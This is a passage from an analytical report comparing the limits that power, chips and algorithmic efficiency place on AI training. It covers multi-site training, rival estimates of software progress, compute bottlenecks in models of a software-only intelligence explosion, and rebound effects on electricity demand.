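The comparison does not show which input is missing, because either more chips or more electricity could raise supply. If chips become 40% more efficient each year, increasing computing 3.4-fold a year requires about 2.4 times as much electricity each year. That is much faster than the 64 to 70% annual growth that EPRI and Epoch AI used for total AI power, so electricity is more likely to become the limit if chip production keeps up this pace.

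### One training run across many sites

A developer that cannot get 10 GW of power at one site might be able to get it by using several. In October 2025 Epoch AI described a design for a 10 GW training run split among about a dozen sites across thousands of kilometres. Each site would need an average of 0.83 GW, less than Colossus 2 had by September 2026.

In the simplest arrangement, every site has a complete copy of the model and trains it on different data. At the end of each step, the sites combine their adjustments so that all copies remain the same. With $n$ sites connected in a ring, each site has to send

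$$2 \times \frac{n-1}{n} \times \text{size of the adjustments}$$

For a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters and two bytes for each adjustment, the adjustments take up 3.2 TB. Each of twelve sites would send about 5.9 TB per step. If a step takes 20 seconds, as it did for V3, and the transfer can use all of that time, each site needs a connection of 2.3 terabits per second, which is about the combined bandwidth of the network cards for only six of V3's GPUs. But the adjustments would then arrive a step late, which can make training less effective. If the chips instead waited for the adjustments, each site would need 47 terabits per second to keep the delay to one second per step.

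The delay from distance is small by comparison. Signals travel through glass fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so going twice round a 4,000 km ring takes 40 milliseconds, or 0.2% of a 20-second step. The delay would matter far more if the sites had to exchange data in every layer of the model, as GPUs that share experts do, so developers would keep that traffic inside each site.

Sites can also combine their adjustments every ten steps instead of every step. This cuts average traffic by 90%, but the copies of the model drift apart in between, and the model may learn less from the same amount of arithmetic. A fault or a slow network at one site can delay the other eleven.

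Google has already trained Gemini models across data centres in more than one metropolitan area, and EPRI and Epoch AI report that it has built clusters spread over 15 to 50 miles. They think developers could in principle synchronise sites thousands of miles apart, but expect large costs for new fibre and some loss of efficiency. Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they train over such distances, probably because a single site is simpler if they can find one with enough power.

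Spreading a run across sites makes it easier to use several smaller grid connections, but it does not reduce the total electricity or the number of chips it needs. If the 10 GW were all IT power, the sites would cost about $380 billion to build at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, excluding the fibre between them.

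## Software gains and new capacity compared

Better software can reduce the electricity a training run needs, which splitting the run between sites cannot. A developer short of power therefore needs to know how much it gains from software in the time a new site takes to open. Utilisation, chip efficiency and site power are fairly easy to put on one scale. Algorithmic efficiency may be the largest factor, but estimates of it differ so much that the choice of estimate can change the result of the comparison.

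### Estimating algorithmic efficiency

Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency from existing models, using each model's training FLOP, release date and some measure of its ability. To measure it directly, they would have to train a model with an old recipe and enough computing to match a new model, which nobody will pay for at frontier scale.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the older standard estimate, based on models from 2012 to 2023. Training FLOP are proportional to parameters times tokens, so if better methods raise the effective number of both each year, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two growth rates. Calculated this way, effective compute doubled every 8.4 months, or grew 2.7 times a year. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3 to 1.8 times a year. The method wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good software at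 any given time. Epoch AI says the true growth could be as much as nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability number per model. They then related capability $C$ to training FLOP $F$:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here $k$ is the capability a developer gains from more computing, and $b$ is the quality of its methods and data. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the FLOP needed for the same capability fall by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k}$. At the average values of 0.297 for $\Delta b$ and 0.168 for $k$, this factor is about 6.

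The weak point is $k$. To measure it, Ho and colleagues needed families of models that differ in size but share a recipe, and they found only three with enough data, all from Meta:

| Family | $k$ | Algorithmic gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times |

Because $k$ is in the exponent, a small change in it greatly changes the annual gain. With $\Delta b$ at 0.3, lowering $k$ from 0.20 to 0.12 raises that gain from a factor of 4.5 to a factor of 12. Ho and colleagues do not know why LLaMA 3.1 gives such a low $k$. Their full range for the annual gain is a factor of 1 to 50.

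The same figures suggest that software accounts for roughly half of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest. Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and better methods and data alone would have raised it by about 0.3, though that estimate could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures because it measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls after a model first reaches it. The median reduction across levels is 16-fold per year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show that such rates are possible. Qwen3-30B-A3B came seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a 40-fold reduction per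 year.

Results for single capability levels range from 2 to 30,000 times a year, so the method is very noisy. One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, two models trained with a lot of compute, had produced the result. Removing them lowered the weighted average to 44 and left the median at 16, and the commenter withdrew the objection. Other problems are that newer models may have trained on material close to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models replace some training compute with more compute at each use. MIRI's overall guess is 20 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

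Catch-up rates help predict how soon smaller companies can copy a capability, but they are a poor guide for a frontier developer, which has no stronger model to learn from.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the historical gains by experiment. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced. Tested together, the same improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, so multiplying published gains can greatly overstate the total.

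Even with generous allowances for better data and sparse experts, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of less than 100 at small scale. The 2024 estimate implied about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They think most of the difference comes from scale, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the run. Extrapolated to the $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP of a notable model in 2023, their results give:

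| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between parameters and data | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

This total is equivalent to a gain of 2.1 times a year. The same inventions might have given someone who stayed at $10^{16}$ FLOP a gain of only 20 times over ten years, or 1.35 times a year.

The growth rate of software efficiency depends on the older recipe used for comparison. Modern transformers with sparse experts gain about 63% a year against LSTMs simply because training runs keep growing. Their advantage over ordinary transformers is a constant factor of two, so that growth rate is zero. The LSTM comparison therefore gives a developer that already uses transformers no reason to expect another 63% gain next year.

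The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is enormous. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on data. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. A guess in its newsletter puts software gains, including post-training, at about 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. At that rate, software would have improved a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The two models have fairly similar designs, so a gain that large is hard to believe unless much of it came from better data.

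Three estimates of software progress agree closely, but their agreement is weak evidence that efficiency improves 3- or 4-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, cites three sources that imply the computing or cost required halves every 8, 6 and 7½ months respectively. One of the three is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and another measures the price of using models instead of the computing needed to train them.

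### Two years from a 1 GW site

Suppose a developer has a site with 1 GW of IT power and trains at 35% utilisation. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, suggests a convenient unit for comparing its options, the number of doublings per year:

$$\beta = \frac{\log_2 R}{\Delta t}$$

where $R$ is the gain and $\Delta t$ the time in years. Gains multiply, but doublings can simply be added.

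| Change | Gain after two years | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation rises from 35% to 50% | 1.4 times | 0.26 |
| Chip energy efficiency rises 40% a year | 2.0 times | 0.49 |
| Site power doubles every ten months | 5.3 times | 1.2 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, 2.1 times a year | 4.4 times | 1.1 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, 3 times a year | 9 times | 1.6 |
| Algorithmic efficiency, 6 times a year | 36 times | 2.6 |
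| Algorithmic efficiency, 16 times a year (catch-up) | 256 times | 4.0 |

The gain in utilisation is equivalent to about 430 MW, the smallest gain in the table. Even at the maximum of 100% utilisation, which no real run reaches, the site would do only 2.9 times as much work as before, well below the 5.3 times from new power.

The chip row assumes that the developer replaces every chip after two years. If the new chips used only half the site's power, the gain would be 1.5. Chip efficiency doubles in 25 months at 40% a year, and in three years at 26%, the average for a larger set of GPUs. The row also assumes that the developer's software uses the new chips as well as it used the old ones. The history of FlashAttention suggests that software can take a year or more to reach that point, so part of the gain in utilisation may only restore what the developer lost by changing chips.

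The row for site power is based on the record holder, and few developers will match its growth. At the 64 to 70% annual growth that EPRI and Epoch AI used for total AI power, capacity grows by a factor of 2.7 to 2.9 in two years. A developer whose site is stuck in the Texas queue gains no capacity, which is a factor of 1.

Algorithmic efficiency has to grow more than 2.3-fold a year to outpace site power that doubles every ten months, and more than 3.2-fold to outpace new power and better chips combined. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 2.1 is below both thresholds, the 2024 estimate of 2.7 is between them, and Ho and colleagues' estimate of 6 is above both. The uncertainty ranges of the last two estimates include both thresholds, so the evidence does not establish whether algorithms or hardware contribute more.

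The ranking of utilisation below chip efficiency is more robust. Over two years, improvements in chip efficiency provide a larger gain than raising utilisation from 35% to 50%, as long as chip efficiency grows by at least 20% a year and the developer replaces all its chips. The main exception is a developer that starts with poor software. Raising utilisation from 20% to 50% gives a 2.5-fold gain, compared with about twofold from two years of chip progress at 40% a year.

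Multiplying the first three gains by 9 for algorithms gives 133 times the effective compute after two years. Without new power, the product is 25, which may still be too high. Researchers measured the algorithmic gain of about 3 times a year while training runs were growing roughly fourfold a year. If much of that gain depends on scale, a developer with a fixed power supply should expect algorithms to contribute less than a factor of 9 over two years.

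### When each gain arrives

A table of gains after two years does not show the order in which they arrive. Suppose engineers raise utilisation steadily from 35% to 50% over the first six months, while the developer builds a second 1 GW site that opens after two years and runs at 35%. The table shows the extra computing from each, measured in years of the original site's output.

| Extra computing after | Higher utilisation | Second site |
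|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 years | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 years | 1.2 | 1 |
| 5 years | 2.0 | 3 |

The second site overtakes the software after three years and four months. If the site had to wait five years for a grid connection, it would overtake the software after eight and a half years. A developer that expects to need computing for a decade should therefore start building the site even with that wait, but one that has to train a model next year can rely only on software improvements, rented chips or equipment it has already ordered.

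Kernel gains arrive quickly because engineers can copy a finished program to every chip of the same type. But they tend to be short-lived, while a grid connection outlasts several generations of chips. If chip efficiency rises 40% a year, the same gigawatt will support 3.8 times as much peak computing after four years.

Algorithmic gains usually reach customers only with the next trained model. They are also the hardest to keep from competitors, especially when a developer publishes its methods, as DeepSeek did. Competitors cannot use SpaceX's turbines in Southaven, so power gives a developer a more lasting advantage.

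Software gains came fastest where initial performance was poor, as with DeepSeek-V4-Pro on AMD's chips, and new power came fastest where the developer accepted higher costs, as SpaceX did with its turbines. Neither case is a reliable guide to how much another month of software work will improve performance or how quickly the next gigawatt will be added.

Physical shortages affect both software work and new capacity, but they affect software less because a team can improve a kernel with a few servers while it waits for a site.

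### Whether software can advance without more hardware

A shortage of chips could also slow software progress, because researchers need computing to test new algorithms. The comparison so far leaves this out by treating software and hardware as separate sources of gain. This possibility has become important in the debate about a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed number of chips.

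Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research with a production function, an equation for how much progress a given amount of computing and labour produces:

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

$$F(K, L) = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

$A$ is the quality of the algorithms, $\dot{A}$ is how fast it improves, $K$ is the computing available for research, and $L$ is research labour, human or artificial. If $\phi$ is below 1, proportional improvements get harder to find as algorithms improve. If $\lambda$ is below 1, researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work. The constant $\theta$ sets overall productivity, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of computing.

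The important number is $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, labour and computing are substitutes, so more researchers can make up for missing chips by designing better experiments. Below 1 they are complements, and extra researchers soon have too little computing to be useful. The table shows what happens to research input $F$ if labour grows but computing does not, with equal weights on the two:

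| $\sigma$ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| close to 0 | no gain | no gain |

Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and computing, so its response to changing prices shows how well one can replace the other. Their baseline estimate is 2.58, which means that if staff became twice as expensive relative to computing, a company would use six times as much computing per employee.

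Their other version measures computing by the number of experiments a company can run at close to frontier scale:

$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

where $x$ is larger than 1 if researchers can learn from smaller experiments. If a test with a thousandth of the computing is good enough, $x$ is 1,000. This version gives a $\sigma$ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour and experiments cannot replace each other at all.

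The two results differ because a unit of computing has become much cheaper relative to staff, while an experiment at frontier scale has become more expensive. Companies have spent a growing share of their money on computing. That looks like substitution of computing for staff if they were buying units of computing, but if they were buying frontier experiments, it suggests they could not do without them even as the price rose.

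Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong. The baseline is also less stable than they suggest. When they calculated the price of computing another way, $\sigma$ fell to 0.89, though this is only about one standard error below the threshold of 1.

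Whitfill and Wu show that a software-only explosion requires $\phi + \lambda$ to exceed 1 if labour and computing are substitutes, and $\phi$ alone to exceed 1 if they are complements. They find the second condition implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI. With a low $\sigma$, however, software would still improve on fixed hardware, but adding researchers would hardly speed it up, and with $\phi$ below 1 the percentage gain would shrink from year to year.

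One reply to the bottleneck argument is that $x$ might rise. If AI researchers became better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones, the same chips would support more useful experiments. Past experience is not encouraging. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". If Gundlach and colleagues are right, researchers may also reject valuable methods whose benefits don't show up in small tests.

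Epoch AI's newsletter argues that most earlier models of an explosion leave out another bottleneck, the size of training runs. If past gains came mainly from using a few inventions at larger scale, those models overstate how much research contributed. Better data could ease this bottleneck, since it may raise capability without larger runs. According to the newsletter, computing bottlenecks will probably be strong, but not strong enough to rule out an explosion.

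Whitfill and Wu later joined a larger group that tried to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate that progress would accelerate by itself if each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the increase at 9% since the launch of coding agents and see signs that it is growing. The calculation relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which are hard to verify. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that algorithmic progress has so far depended on growth in computing, and that shortages of power or capital could slow that growth.

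Other recent work focuses on labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI takes over research tasks that only people can do now, and explicitly leaves computing bottlenecks for later research. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers could be slow because their work is hard to divide and recombine. Large teams of performance engineers face the same coordination problem on a far smaller scale, and more chips would not solve it.

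An experiment would be more informative than another regression on four companies. A developer could give similar research teams different amounts of computing and compare how much each improves a training recipe over several months. Until someone publishes such a result, it is safer to assume that software progress slows, but not necessarily stops, when computing for experiments runs short.

### Cheaper computing and total electricity use

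Rapid advances in software may not reduce developers' electricity use. When efficiency lowers the cost of computing, people use more of it, and this rebound effect can cancel the electricity savings.

Suppose better software lets the same chips produce $G$ times as many tokens with the same power, and the price per token falls by the same factor. If the price elasticity of demand is $\varepsilon$, demand grows by $G^{\varepsilon}$, and electricity use changes by

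$$\frac{G^{\varepsilon}}{G} = G^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

If software doubles the output from each unit of electricity, electricity use falls by 29% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, stays the same when $\varepsilon$ is 1, and rises by 41% when $\varepsilon$ is 1.5.

A chip that saves only electricity has a much smaller rebound. Electricity is about 9% of the cost of owning and running a large AI site, so halving the electricity needed for the same computing lowers the total cost by only 4.5%. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, customers would use only about 7% more computing, so electricity use would still fall by 46%. Faster kernels also spread the cost of the chips and the building over more tokens, so they lower prices more and encourage more use.

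This assumes that the developer can buy as much power as it wants. A developer with a fixed grid connection and customers waiting will use any capacity that more efficient software frees. Its site still draws the same gigawatt, and the whole gain goes into more computing.

The power used to train frontier models has kept doubling each year while chips have become more efficient. Epoch AI's growth rates for power and chip efficiency imply that the computing used in the largest training runs grew about 2.8-fold a year. This growth is consistent with a large rebound but does not prove one, because developers might have expanded nearly as fast with less efficient chips.

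Inference prices give a rough estimate of how demand responds to efficiency gains. A study cited in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Demand for tokens appears to grow about tenfold a year. If lower prices caused all of that growth, the price elasticity of demand would be between 1 and 1.4, and efficiency gains would leave electricity use unchanged or raise it. But many people use more tokens because models can do more, so the true elasticity is probably lower.

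Training can absorb efficiency gains even more easily, because each improvement in a model takes so much more computing. Lu uses a curve on which the error that training can still remove falls in proportion to computing raised to the power of −0.063. On that curve, cutting this error by a tenth takes 5.3 times as much computing, and the record site's power grows by about the same factor in two years. Lu concludes that AI can keep scaling only if efficiency keeps doubling. His argument assumes, without testing it, that developers will continue to want better models even when they require this much more computing. DeepSeek, at least, trained the much larger V4-Pro when it could have used its new methods to save computing.
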